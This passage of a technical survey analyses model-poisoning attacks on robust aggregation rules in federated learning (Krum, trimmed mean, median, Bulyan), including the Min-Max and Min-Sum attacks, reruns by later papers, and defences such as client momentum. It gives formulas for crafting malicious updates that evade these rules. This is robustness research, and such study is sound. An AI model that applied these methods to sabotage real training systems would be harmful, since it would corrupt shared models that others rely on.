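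There is no obvious yes-or-no test for the trimmed mean and the median. The attacker could check whether the distance from $\mu$ has grown, but this distance stops growing once the malicious values lie beyond all honest ones, which happens at $\gamma = 0.67$ in the toy round with the inverse unit vector. Larger values don't weaken the attack under these two rules, so the attacker can skip the search and send enormous ones. Only the signs of $p$ matter then, and they are the same for the inverse unit vector and the inverse sign.

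*Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) builds on the same framework but uses a simpler search. The attacker tries values of $\gamma$ across a preset range and keeps the one that moves the server's result farthest. This search needs no yes-or-no test, and the paper reports that it produces strong attacks.

### Choosing a direction by rehearsal

The best direction depends on the task. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, a convolutional network, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that the inverse standard deviation was best under every rule except Krum, for which the inverse unit vector was best. Against Multi-Krum, for example, the attack had an impact of 36.8 points with the inverse standard deviation, 16.3 with the inverse sign and 14.2 with the inverse unit vector. On MNIST, the inverse sign was best under every rule. The inverse unit vector was best on Purchase, a set of shopping records that the model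 sorts into 100 types of customer.

A poor choice of perturbation can even raise the model's accuracy. On MNIST under Krum, the attack with the inverse unit vector raised accuracy by 4.7 points, while the inverse sign lowered it by 24.1. A likely reason is that Krum normally returns a single noisy update. If $\gamma$ is smaller than $\lVert\mu\rVert$, the malicious update is a shortened copy of the honest mean, which points in a better direction than almost any single honest update. Under the noise model, this happens whenever the ratio $\rho$ of the honest updates' spread to the length of their mean is below about 0.78. Baruch and colleagues' attack also raised Krum's accuracy on Purchase, by 15.8 points.

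Similar arithmetic may explain the results for Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10. If the server averages 10 malicious and 17 honest updates, the result is about $\mu + 0.37\,\gamma p$. With the inverse unit vector, $\gamma$ must exceed 2.7 times the length of $\mu$ to reverse the training step, and a smaller $\gamma$ only slows training. The inverse standard deviation can move the model just as far, but mostly perpendicular to $\mu$, to places where honest training would not have taken it.

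The attacker cannot know in advance which direction will do the most damage, so Shejwalkar and Houmansadr have it test each one in a simulation. Suppose the attacker controls 20 of 100 clients and knows the aggregation rule. It simulates a small federated system in which those 20 clients' data stand in for the data of 20 honest clients, and it adds 4 simulated malicious clients. It trains a model under attack once for each direction and picks the direction that does the most damage. In their experiments, that direction also did the most damage in the full system, for every dataset and rule tested.

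This requires the attacker to do several training runs before the real one begins. These trial runs also need data that resemble the honest clients' data, although the ranking they produced also held in the real run on FEMNIST, where each client holds one person's handwriting.

There is no evidence that the best possible direction is among these three, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr leave the question open. *Back to the Drawing Board* computes a new direction in each round. The attacker trains the current global model by gradient ascent to increase the loss on data from the clients it controls. It scales the resulting update down if the update is longer than the average honest one, then searches for the multiple that moves the server's aggregate farthest. The direction therefore depends on the current model as well as the dataset.

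### How much damage the tuned attacks did

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compared their tailored attacks with Fang and colleagues' on four datasets, with 20 percent of clients malicious. CIFAR-10 had 50 clients, Purchase 80 and MNIST 100, all with IID data. FEMNIST, which covers 62 handwritten letters and digits, had 3,400 clients, and the server sampled 60 of them each round. Each result is the average of three runs.

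The table gives attack impacts in points for attackers with full knowledge. In each cell, the first number is for Fang and colleagues' attack and the second is for the tuned attack. VGG11 is a deeper convolutional network than AlexNet.

| Data and model | Krum | Multi-Krum | Bulyan | AFA | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 21.8 / 43.6 | 12.6 / 36.8 | 12.3 / 45.6 | 7.0 / 47.0 | 15.8 / 45.8 | 12.9 / 40.9 |
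| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 21.1 / 49.1 | 8.5 / 32.5 | 25.9 / 53.0 | 10.2 / 42.3 | 25.2 / 37.2 | 24.7 / 34.5 |
| Purchase | 6.0 / 61.3 | 13.7 / 21.4 | 14.7 / 28.7 | 1.5 / 3.4 | 1.8 / 23.4 | 0.2 / 11.0 |
| MNIST | 20.5 / 33.9 | 11.5 / 18.6 | 6.9 / 7.5 | 0.7 / 2.5 | 1.8 / 11.0 | 1.7 / 4.4 |
| FEMNIST | 18.3 / 30.0 | 34.5 / 78.8 | 38.9 / 41.0 | 6.2 / 77.0 | 7.2 / 24.3 | 2.7 / 30.2 |

The tuned attack did more damage in every case. Under Krum, it reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing on CIFAR-10 and Purchase. Bulyan did better than Multi-Krum on MNIST and FEMNIST but worse on CIFAR-10 and Purchase, probably because its second stage averages so few values.

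Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report in their abstract that their attacks reduce accuracy by 1.5 to 60 times as much as earlier ones. Such ratios mean little here. In the table, the ratio under Bulyan is only about 1.1 on both MNIST and FEMNIST, and the largest ratio, 55, comes from dividing 11.0 points by 0.2. The difference in points is a better guide, but it is uncertain by a few points. Under the median on Purchase, for example, the tuned attack had an impact of 14.1 points with partial knowledge but only 11.0 with full knowledge. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute such reversals to random variation between runs.

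Partial knowledge usually made little difference to the tuned attack's impact. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, the impact was still 43.1 points under Krum, 35.3 under Multi-Krum and 45.0 under the trimmed mean, though it fell from 45.6 to 34.6 under Bulyan. Elsewhere, the impact fell most under Krum, from 49.1 to 32.2 points on VGG11 and from 30.0 to 2.9 on FEMNIST. An attack on Krum needs exact knowledge of the honest updates, because if $\gamma$ is even slightly too large, Krum returns an honest update and the attack fails for that round. Under the trimmed mean, an error in $\gamma$ has almost no effect on the attack's impact.

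An attacker may need far fewer than 20 percent of clients. With partial knowledge and 5 percent of clients, the attack on Krum reduced accuracy to random guessing on both Purchase and CIFAR-10 with AlexNet. Sampling clients weakened the attack more. With AlexNet on CIFAR-10, using 10 of the 50 clients in each round cut the full-knowledge attack's impact from 43.6 to 34.0 points under Krum and from 45.8 to 14.0 under the trimmed mean. With this sampling, about 8 percent of rounds include no malicious client, and another 27 percent include only one.

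The comparison is somewhat unfair to Fang and colleagues. They designed attacks for Krum and for the two coordinate-wise rules, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used the Krum attack unchanged against Multi-Krum, Bulyan and AFA. Part of the gap in those three columns therefore comes from tailoring that nobody had attempted before. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also describe the Krum attack as starting from the honest mean, whereas the original starts from the global model the server sent out.

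### Why an optimal attack on the trimmed mean does less damage

The trimmed mean results are harder to explain. Fang and colleagues' full-knowledge attack is the exact optimum of their objective for this rule, yet its impact on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet was 15.8 points, compared with 45.8 for the tuned attack.

A larger shift per round cannot explain the tuned attack's result, because both attacks can reach the trimmed mean's limit of about $0.42\,\sigma$ per parameter, which is the same upward and downward. The attacks differ in the direction in which they push each parameter.

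Fang and colleagues' attack recomputes the signs in every round. If honest training would raise a parameter in one round and lower it in the next, the attack pushes it down and then up, and the two pushes largely cancel. The inverse standard deviation, which worked best on CIFAR-10, never changes sign because standard deviations are positive. It pushes every parameter the same way in every round, so the shifts can add up. This explanation is an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr instead credit their objective and the choice of the most harmful direction, but they do not explain why that direction is more harmful.

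In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) measured the cancellation directly. They attacked the trimmed mean on MNIST with Fang and colleagues' method and measured what share of the malicious update's signs changed from one round to the next. For nearly the first 1,000 rounds, about 10 percent changed, and the model's error rate was high. Over roughly the last 1,500 rounds, more than 40 percent changed, close to the 50 percent expected from random signs, and the model recovered. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr judge an attack by the best model from any round, so in their experiments such a recovery would erase most of the attack's impact.

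Baruch and colleagues' attack also supports the explanation. It uses the inverse standard deviation too, but its values stay inside the honest range, so it shifts the trimmed mean less per round than Fang and colleagues' attack. It still did more damage under the trimmed mean in all five settings in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's experiments.

A constant direction cannot explain the results on MNIST and Purchase, where the best directions were the inverse sign and the inverse unit vector. The signs of both change whenever those of the honest mean do. With a large $\gamma$, the server's result should be practically the same as under Fang and colleagues' attack. But the tuned attack had an impact of 11.0 points on MNIST and 23.4 on Purchase, while theirs had an impact of 1.8 points on both.

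Xie, Fang and Gong also reran all three attacks and got quite different results. They used 1,200 honest clients and 240 malicious ones, sampled a tenth of the clients in each round, and gave every attacker full knowledge. The table compares the attacks' impacts under the trimmed mean, in points. The CIFAR-10 figures from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr are for AlexNet.

| Data | Experiments by | Fang and colleagues' attack | Tuned attack | Baruch and colleagues' attack |
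|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | 1.8 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| | Xie, Fang and Gong | 3.5 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | 15.8 | 45.8 | 22.8 |
| | Xie, Fang and Gong | 15.4 | 18.8 | 0.5 |
| Purchase | Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | 1.8 | 23.4 | 2.3 |
| | Xie, Fang and Gong | 61.7 | 56.9 | 0.4 |
| FEMNIST | Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | 7.2 | 24.3 | 19.1 |
| | Xie, Fang and Gong | 14.9 | 15.8 | 1.5 |

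In the later experiments, Fang and colleagues' attack and the tuned attack do about equally well, as the single-round analysis predicts if the tuned attack uses the inverse sign or the inverse unit vector. Baruch and colleagues' attack keeps the same direction throughout but has almost no effect, so a constant direction is not enough if the shift in each round is too small.

The size of the gap that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found on the trimmed mean is therefore doubtful. In Mouri and colleagues' retest, Fang and colleagues' attack also had a much larger impact on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet. The constant direction probably explains part of the tuned attack's advantage on CIFAR-10. On MNIST and Purchase, the advantage more plausibly comes from differences in how the experimenters implemented the older attack and measured accuracy.

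## The Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks on an unknown rule

A server operator can make tailored attacks harder by keeping the aggregation rule secret. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr consider this realistic because a platform may hide its rule, or the rule's settings, to protect its model. The attacker can still guess the rule, but an attack tailored to the wrong one loses most of its effect, as Fang and colleagues found when they used an attack designed for Krum against the trimmed mean.

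Shejwalkar and Houmansadr therefore designed two agnostic attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum. They observed that robust rules mostly discard or weaken updates that are far from the honest ones, have an unusual distribution of values, or are unusually long or short. But honest updates also differ from one another, and a rule that rejected everything at their usual distances would have little left to aggregate. The attacker can therefore place malicious updates about as far from the honest updates as those are from one another. Mouri and colleagues still used this division between agnostic and tailored attacks in 2026.

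### The two constraints

In both attacks, every malicious client sends the same update, $\mu + \gamma p$, and the attacker looks for the largest $\gamma$ that satisfies a constraint. Below, $i$ and $j$ index the honest updates the attacker knows.

Min-Max limits the largest distance from the malicious update to any honest one. It may not exceed the largest distance between two honest updates:

$$\max_{i} \lVert \mu + \gamma p - u_i \rVert_2 \;\le\; \max_{i,j} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert_2 .$$

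Min-Sum adds up squared distances instead. The malicious update's total may not exceed the largest total of any honest update:

$$\sum_{i} \lVert \mu + \gamma p - u_i \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; \max_{i} \sum_{j} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert_2^2 .$$

An attacker with partial knowledge uses the same formulas with its own clients' honest updates.

The perturbation direction $p$ is again the inverse unit vector, the inverse standard deviation or the inverse sign. The attacker simulates attacks on several candidate rules and chooses the direction that does the most damage under the largest number of them. For CIFAR-10 this is the inverse standard deviation. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the server's rule, but still needs a list of plausible rules to choose $p$.

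Neither constraint contains $m$, so the malicious update in Min-Max and Min-Sum stays just as far from the benign updates when the attacker has fewer clients. In Baruch and colleagues' attack, the shift $z$ shrinks in that case.

### Solving both constraints without a search

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr find $\gamma$ with the same search as in their tailored attacks, but Min-Sum has a much simpler solution. Write $h = n - m$ for the number of honest updates and $d_i = u_i - \mu$ for their deviations from the mean. The deviations sum to zero, so for any vector $v$

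$$\sum_i \lVert v - u_i \rVert^2 = h\,\lVert v - \mu \rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert d_i \rVert^2 .$$

The last sum doesn't depend on $v$. It therefore appears on both sides of the Min-Sum constraint and cancels, which leaves

$$\lVert \gamma p \rVert \le \max_i \lVert d_i \rVert , \qquad \gamma = \frac{\max_i \lVert d_i \rVert}{\lVert p \rVert} .$$

Min-Sum thus places the malicious update exactly as far from the honest mean as the farthest honest update.

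Min-Max has an exact solution too. With $D$ for the largest distance between two honest updates, each honest update gives a quadratic inequality in $\gamma$, and the tightest one decides:

$$\gamma = \min_i \frac{p \cdot d_i + \sqrt{(p \cdot d_i)^2 + \lVert p \rVert^2\,(D^2 - \lVert d_i \rVert^2)}}{\lVert p \rVert^2} .$$

These formulas avoid the error in the printed search procedure and would also save time. Both attacks were among the slowest that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) timed in *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defenses.

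### Both attacks in the toy round

The honest updates farthest from the mean in the toy round are (1.1, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.8). Each is 0.316 from the mean, and they lie on opposite sides of it, so they are 0.632 apart. With the inverse unit vector, Min-Sum therefore gives $\gamma \approx 0.32$ and the malicious update (0.72, 0.36).

For Min-Max, the honest update (1.2, 0.6) sets the limit because the attacker moves directly away from it. The malicious update reaches a distance of 0.632 from this honest update at $\gamma \approx 0.41$, where it equals (0.63, 0.32).

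Krum narrowly rejects the Min-Sum update. Its score is 0.109, while the honest update (0.8, 0.5) scores 0.104 because the two malicious copies are among its nearest neighbors. Krum rejects the Min-Max update by a wider margin and returns (0.8, 0.5) in both cases. Both attacks still have some effect, since the returned update is 0.2 from the honest mean, twice as far as the one Krum picked under the crude attack.

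The result depends on the direction. The table gives the distances from the honest mean.

| Direction | Farthest Krum accepts | Min-Sum | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse unit vector | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Inverse standard deviation | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Inverse sign | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Krum would accept the Min-Sum update in two of the three directions and the Min-Max update in none.

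With the inverse unit vector, each of the other rules returns almost the same result under both attacks. The median returns (0.90, 0.40) under both, and the trimmed mean returns (0.90, 0.42) under Min-Sum and (0.90, 0.41) under Min-Max. The crude attack with (−100, −100) produces almost the same results.

### Whether Min-Max always goes farther

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr say that Min-Sum's constraint is stricter and that Min-Max searches a much larger radius. They use this to explain why Min-Sum does better against Krum and Bulyan. Their description fits the toy round but does not hold in general.

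Suppose a model has one parameter and five honest clients send 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. The mean is 1, and the attacker wants to push it down. Min-Sum allows a distance of 4 from the mean, so the attacker can send −3. Min-Max allows a distance of at most 5 from any honest value, so the attacker can go no lower than 0. With a single parameter, a malicious value under Min-Max can never fall outside the range of the honest values, because it would then be farther from the opposite end of the range than the two ends are from each other.

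Large models behave differently again. If the noise is independent across a million parameters, the deviations of any two honest clients are nearly perpendicular, and a fixed direction $p$ is nearly perpendicular to all of them. Let $a$ be the length of the longest deviation and $b$ the length of the second longest. By Pythagoras, $D^2 = a^2 + b^2$. The malicious update, at a distance $r$ from the mean, is farthest from the honest update with the longest deviation, and Min-Max requires

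$$r^2 + a^2 \le a^2 + b^2 , \qquad \text{so} \qquad r \le b .$$

Min-Sum allows $r \le a$. If all deviations are equally long, both attacks have the same limit, about $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. If one client has unusually noisy data, Min-Sum lets the malicious update lie as far from the benign mean as that client's update, while Min-Max limits it to the distance of the second-noisiest client's update.

The deviations sum to zero, so they cannot be exactly perpendicular. With 80 honest updates of equal noise, this gives Min-Max about 1 percent more room than Min-Sum. Min-Max therefore becomes the tighter constraint once the longest deviation exceeds the second longest by slightly more than 1 percent. If the attacker knows only 10 updates, Min-Max gives about 11 percent more room than Min-Sum.

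Min-Max has a large advantage when the honest updates differ mainly along a few shared directions. If the two farthest updates lie on opposite sides of the mean, as in the toy round, and $p$ is perpendicular to the line between them, Min-Max can place the malicious update up to $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ times as far from the mean as Min-Sum can.

Under independent noise, Krum accepts a displacement of up to about $1.28\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ when 20 of 100 clients are malicious. It should therefore accept both Min-Max and Min-Sum, which reach roughly four fifths of the distance that an attack tailored to Krum can. For Krum to accept Min-Sum but reject Min-Max, the honest updates must share some structure that the independent noise model leaves out.

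Another possible explanation is that the experiments used a stricter bound than the one in the formula. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr write that the malicious total must be smaller than that of "any" honest update. Their formula compares it with the largest honest total, but "any" could also mean every honest update. The bound would then be the smallest honest total, and the malicious update would have to be at least as close to the mean as the closest honest one. In the toy round, this would lower $\gamma$ from 0.32 to 0.10 for the inverse unit vector, and Krum would accept such an update much more readily. With this bound, Min-Sum really would have been the stricter attack.

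### Measured damage without access to honest updates

In the same experiments as their tailored attacks, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compared Min-Max and Min-Sum with Baruch and colleagues' *A Little Is Enough*, the leading agnostic attack at the time. The table gives attack impacts in points when 20 percent of clients are malicious and the attacker knows neither the rule nor the honest updates. Each cell lists the impacts of *A Little Is Enough*, Min-Max and Min-Sum, in that order.

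| Data and model | Krum | Multi-Krum | Bulyan | AFA | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 18.1 / 13.7 / 30.2 | 19.7 / 31.7 / 30.4 | 30.0 / 40.6 / 41.1 | 5.5 / 22.2 / 16.0 | 19.4 / 38.7 / 27.9 | 19.7 / 34.1 / 39.5 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 22.4 / 10.1 / 25.9 | 23.3 / 32.3 / 25.9 | 33.2 / 42.7 / 46.6 | 10.3 / 19.9 / 10.2 | 24.2 / 33.9 / 20.4 | 28.3 / 34.0 / 29.7 |
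| Purchase | −17.7 / 61.1 / 61.0 | 1.7 / 19.8 / 16.4 | 8.4 / 28.0 / 30.3 | 0.2 / 1.3 / 0.5 | 1.9 / 26.8 / 14.6 | −1.6 / 13.4 / 12.6 |
| MNIST | 9.4 / 0.7 / 25.3 | 3.3 / 15.0 / 12.6 | 6.7 / 5.1 / 7.7 | 0.5 / 0.4 / 1.6 | 5.1 / 8.9 / 8.5 | 1.8 / 3.4 / 2.0 |
| FEMNIST | 0.2 / 1.1 / 8.0 | 10.2 / 79.5 / 61.4 | 20.5 / 18.7 / 30.4 | 4.6 / 74.0 / 46.0 | 14.4 / 24.7 / 25.2 | 5.8 / 19.8 / 16.6 |

In each of the 30 cases, at least one of the new attacks did more damage than *A Little Is Enough*. Min-Sum did more damage in 28 cases and Min-Max in 24.

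The introduction to Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's paper gives different figures for CIFAR-10 with AlexNet. It lists impacts of 45.6 points for the tailored attack and 44.5 for the agnostic one when the attacker cannot see the honest updates, but these are the full-knowledge results for Bulyan. The partial-knowledge results are 34.6 and 41.1, respectively.

Min-Sum did more damage than Min-Max against Bulyan on every dataset and against Krum on every dataset except Purchase, where the two were practically equal. Min-Max did more damage against Multi-Krum on every dataset. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that Multi-Krum selects fewer of the Min-Max updates, but those it selects lie farther out and shift the average more. On FEMNIST, Krum resisted both attacks fairly well. They attribute this to the wide spread of the honest updates, which leads the attacker to send an update so far out that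 Krum easily discards it.

The negative numbers mean that *A Little Is Enough* raised accuracy. The largest gain was under Krum on Purchase, where accuracy rose from 62.1 percent to nearly 80. This happened because the slightly shifted mean is less noisy than the single honest update Krum would otherwise return. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr likewise say that the small perturbation acts as regularization. Min-Max and Min-Sum move the update far enough to avoid this effect. Both reduced the same model to about random guessing, and 10 percent of clients were enough for Min-Sum to do so.

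### Why the larger shift matters

On CIFAR-10, all three attacks shift along the standard deviations of the honest updates, so they differ mainly in the size of the shift, $\gamma$. With 10 malicious clients out of 50, Baruch and colleagues' two formulas give a shift of 0.47 or 0.25 standard deviations. Under the simple noise model, Min-Max and Min-Sum both give about 1. Baruch and colleagues used a shift of 1 in their CIFAR-10 experiments, so in that model their attack was nearly the same as Min-Sum. The new attacks' main contribution here is a better way to choose $\gamma$.

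The trimmed mean shows what this is worth. For normally distributed honest values and 20 percent malicious clients, the result moves as follows.

| Attack | Shift sent | Shift of the trimmed mean | Measured impact, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Little Is Enough* | $0.25\,\sigma$ or $0.47\,\sigma$ | $0.08\,\sigma$ or $0.16\,\sigma$ | 19.4 |
| Min-Max and Min-Sum | about $1\,\sigma$ | $0.31\,\sigma$ | 38.7 and 27.9 |
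| Tailored attack | beyond all honest values | $0.42\,\sigma$ | 45.0 |

The model predicts the right order but doesn't explain the 11-point gap between Min-Max and Min-Sum. It is less accurate for the median. It predicts that a shift of $0.47\,\sigma$ does as much harm as a larger one and that even $0.25\,\sigma$ comes close, but *A Little Is Enough* had only about half the impact of the other two attacks. Real updates are evidently less neatly distributed than the model assumes.

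An attacker who doesn't know the rule stays close to the honest updates, which reduces the damage under rules that ignore distance, such as the trimmed mean. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, the gap between the better agnostic attack and the tailored attack was small for Multi-Krum, with impacts of 31.7 and 35.3 points. It was larger for Krum, at 30.2 against 43.1, partly because the agnostic attacker used a direction that suits the other rules better. The gap was largest for AFA, at 22.2 against 46.8.

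In some cases the agnostic attack did more damage than the tailored one. Against Multi-Krum on FEMNIST, Min-Max had an impact of 79.5 points and the tailored attack 57.1, both with partial knowledge. The tailored attack requires the server to select every malicious update, which evidently kept its $\gamma$ too low. The impact of a tailored attack is therefore not an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve.

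The advantage of Min-Max and Min-Sum over *A Little Is Enough* shrank when the server sampled 10 of the 50 CIFAR-10 clients in each round. With AlexNet and partial knowledge, *A Little Is Enough* then had the largest impact of the three under Krum, at 14.9 points, compared with 13.7 for Min-Sum and 8.7 for Min-Max. Under the median, Min-Max still had an impact of 15.8 points, while *A Little Is Enough* slightly improved the model.

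### Independent tests

Zhang and colleagues ran all three attacks on MNIST with LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and on CIFAR-10 with the much deeper ResNet-18. They averaged the results over many defenses, including newer ones that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr did not test. The table shows attack impacts in points for clients that take one training step per round.

| Data | *A Little Is Enough* | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
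|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 8.2 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| MNIST, non-IID | 62.1 | 66.1 | 67.7 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 0.3 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 5.3 | 13.1 | 12.4 |

Min-Max and Min-Sum never differ by more than 1.6 points. This fits the calculation for nearly perpendicular deviations, but it is weak evidence because averaging can hide large differences. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's AlexNet results, the six impacts average 30.2 points for Min-Max and 30.9 for Min-Sum, even though the two attacks differ by more than 16 points under Krum.

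The benchmark confirms that *A Little Is Enough* is weak on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small $z$ that the attack's formula produces and say that $z$ needs manual tuning.

Zhang and colleagues' results do not confirm that Min-Max and Min-Sum are the strongest general-purpose attacks. Averaged over all their CIFAR-10 settings, accuracy was 65.7 percent under either attack, but 50.5 percent under Fang and colleagues' Krum attack and 50.3 percent when malicious clients sent random noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that too much effort to evade detection can weaken an attack. Several of the defenses they tested fail against large, crude updates, but an attacker who stays within the spread of honest updates cannot exploit this weakness.

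Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *FedGraM*, found a different order under the trimmed mean. They trained on non-IID CIFAR-10 data with 500 clients, of which the server sampled 50 per round, and recorded the best accuracy from any round. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Malicious clients | *A Little Is Enough* | Fang and colleagues' attack | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 65.6 | 70.4 | 70.7 |
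| 10% | 57.3 | 66.0 | 61.1 |
| 15% | 48.8 | 57.5 | 50.8 |

*A Little Is Enough* did the most damage at every level, 2 to 5 points more than Min-Max, whereas Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had found Min-Max twice as damaging under this rule. Min-Max did more damage against CRFL, which clips the model's parameters and adds noise to them. With 15 percent malicious clients, accuracy was 32.7 percent under Min-Max and 62.7 percent under *A Little Is Enough*. Because the order depended on the defense, no single agnostic attack is enough to test a new one.

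### Altered versions of Min-Sum

Some later papers state a different Min-Sum constraint. Zhang and colleagues limit the sum of the malicious update's squared distances to the honest updates by the sum of squared distances over all pairs of honest updates, instead of the largest such sum for any one honest update. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FedReview*, also sum over all pairs but use unsquared distances.

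Both changes greatly loosen the constraint. The table shows how far a single malicious update could move under each version, with each pair counted in both orders. The last column assumes 80 honest clients with perpendicular deviations of equal length.

| Version | Toy round, inverse unit vector | 80 honest clients, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | 0.32 | 1 |
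| Zhang and colleagues | 0.73 | about 13 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1.47 | about 110 |

In the toy round, Zheng and colleagues' version would reverse the malicious update to about (−0.31, −0.16). In a large model, either version would put the update far beyond anything Krum accepts. Zhang and colleagues' code probably follows the original constraint, since an update 13 times as far out would be unlikely to produce almost the same results as Min-Max. Zheng and colleagues' altered formula matters less in their experiments, which rely mainly on another attack.

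That other attack sends $-\epsilon\mu$ with a chosen $\epsilon$, as in inner product manipulation. With the inverse unit vector, Min-Max and Min-Sum take the same form, and the original Min-Sum sets

$$\epsilon = \frac{\max_i \lVert u_i - \mu \rVert}{\lVert \mu \rVert} - 1 .$$

The malicious update therefore points backward only if at least one honest update's distance from the mean exceeds the mean's length. In the toy round, $\epsilon$ is −0.72, so the attacker sends a shortened version of the honest mean. Zheng and colleagues also found that Min-Max did little damage when clients trained for five epochs between rounds, even under plain averaging.

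## How small deviations accumulate over rounds

An aggregation rule can keep the error small in every round and still let an attacker ruin the model over thousands of rounds. Suppose an attacker shifts one parameter of the server's result upward by $0.1\,\sigma$ in every round. Honest values vary by $\sigma$, so nobody can see the shift in a single round. But the shifts add up in full, while noise partly cancels. After 100 rounds, the shifts total $10\,\sigma$, about as much as one client's accumulated noise. After 10,000 rounds, they total $1{,}000\,\sigma$, while the noise reaches only about $100\,\sigma$.

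Honest training resists the drift. Suppose a model has one parameter $x$ and the loss $\frac{\kappa}{2}x^2$, where $\kappa$ measures how sharply the loss curves. The honest gradient is $\kappa x$, which grows as the model moves away from the minimum at 0. If the attacker adds a constant $\Delta$ to the gradient in every round, the model settles where $\Delta$ and the honest gradient cancel, at a distance of $\Delta/\kappa$ from the minimum and with a loss of $\Delta^2/(2\kappa)$. More rounds or a lower learning rate do not change that point, which can be very far from the minimum if the loss is nearly flat.

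In *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) tested whether accumulation causes the damage. They ran the *A Little Is Enough* attack against the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, first in its usual form and then with the sign of the perturbation reversed every other round. With the reversals, the malicious updates were just as far from the honest mean, but the model trained normally. In the usual form, consecutive perturbations had an average cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

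### The theorem on memoryless rules

Karimireddy and colleagues proved a limit for every permutation-invariant method, meaning one whose result stays the same if the clients swap names in any round. All memoryless rules have this property, because a client's name tells the server nothing if it keeps no records. Let $\kappa$ now be the strong-convexity constant, the smallest curvature of the loss in any direction. For any such method, there is a training problem on which the final loss exceeds the minimum by at least the order of

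$$\frac{m}{n} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{\kappa} .$$

For a model with several parameters, $\sigma^2$ here is the total variance of a client's gradient, not the variance per parameter.

The proof constructs two one-parameter problems that look the same to the server. In both, rare gradients occur with probability $q = m/(6n)$.

1. In the first problem, all clients are honest. A client's gradient is usually $\kappa x$, but with probability $q$ it is $\kappa x - \sigma/\sqrt{q}$. The average gradient is $\kappa x - \sigma\sqrt{q}$, so the best model is $x = \sigma\sqrt{q}/\kappa$.
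2. In the second problem, every honest gradient is exactly $\kappa x$, and the best model is $x = 0$. In each round, the attacker has some of its clients send $\kappa x - \sigma/\sqrt{q}$, as many as would have drawn the rare gradient in the first problem.

The server receives the same collection of numbers in both problems, so it must produce the same model. If it chooses the midpoint of the two minima, its loss exceeds the minimum by $q\sigma^2/(8\kappa)$ in both problems, and any other choice gives a higher loss in one of them.

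With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, $q$ is 1/30, so about three clients send the rare gradient in a typical round. The imitation fails only if more than 20 clients would have to send it, which has a probability below one in ten billion per round. The theorem's formal condition, $m \ge 4(1 + \log t)$ for $t$ rounds, covers only 54 rounds here because the proof uses a loose estimate.

The malicious gradients in this construction are easy to spot because they lie $5.5\,\sigma$ from the others. A median would ignore them and solve the second problem perfectly, but it would fail on the first, where there is no attacker. The theorem therefore proves that no memoryless rule can correctly handle both rare honest data and malicious clients, not that a small hidden shift defeats every such rule.

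A server that tracks client identities across rounds can tell the two problems apart, because the rare gradients come from different clients each time in the first problem but always from the same 20 in the second. This works only if the set of malicious clients stays fixed. If the set can change every round, the lower bound applies to all methods, including those with memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, so that an attacker cannot keep returning under new identities.

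### Client momentum

The server does not have to keep the records itself. In the method of Karimireddy and colleagues, each client sends a running average of its gradients, called momentum:

$$v_t = (1-b)\,g_t + b\,v_{t-1} ,$$

where $g_t$ is the new gradient and $b$ is between 0 and 1. El Mhamdi and colleagues' running total is the same vector multiplied by $1/(1-b)$.

The latest gradient has weight $1-b$, the one before it $(1-b)b$, then $(1-b)b^2$ and so on, and the weights add up to 1. If the noise is independent from round to round, the variance of the average in each parameter is

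$$(1-b)^2\,(1 + b^2 + b^4 + \dots)\,\sigma^2 = \frac{1-b}{1+b}\,\sigma^2 .$$

For $b = 0.9$, this variance is $0.053\,\sigma^2$, which gives a standard deviation of $0.23\,\sigma$. For $b = 0.99$, the standard deviation is $0.07\,\sigma$. A constant malicious shift keeps its full size because the averaging weights add up to 1. A shift of $1\,\sigma$, which was hard to distinguish from honest variation before averaging, now lies 4.4 standard deviations from the honest mean for $b = 0.9$ and 14 for $b = 0.99$.

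The attacker can send any update, so it will shrink its shift to fit the new spread. But in the one-parameter example, the added loss grows with the square of the shift, so a shift 0.23 times the original size adds only about 5 percent as much loss, and a shift 0.07 times the original size adds about 0.5 percent as much.

Momentum has the drawback of including gradients computed on older versions of the model. It also removes only noise. If clients hold different kinds of data, their gradients differ in the same way in every round, so averaging over time does not remove that part of the spread, and the attacker can still use it.

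### Centered clipping

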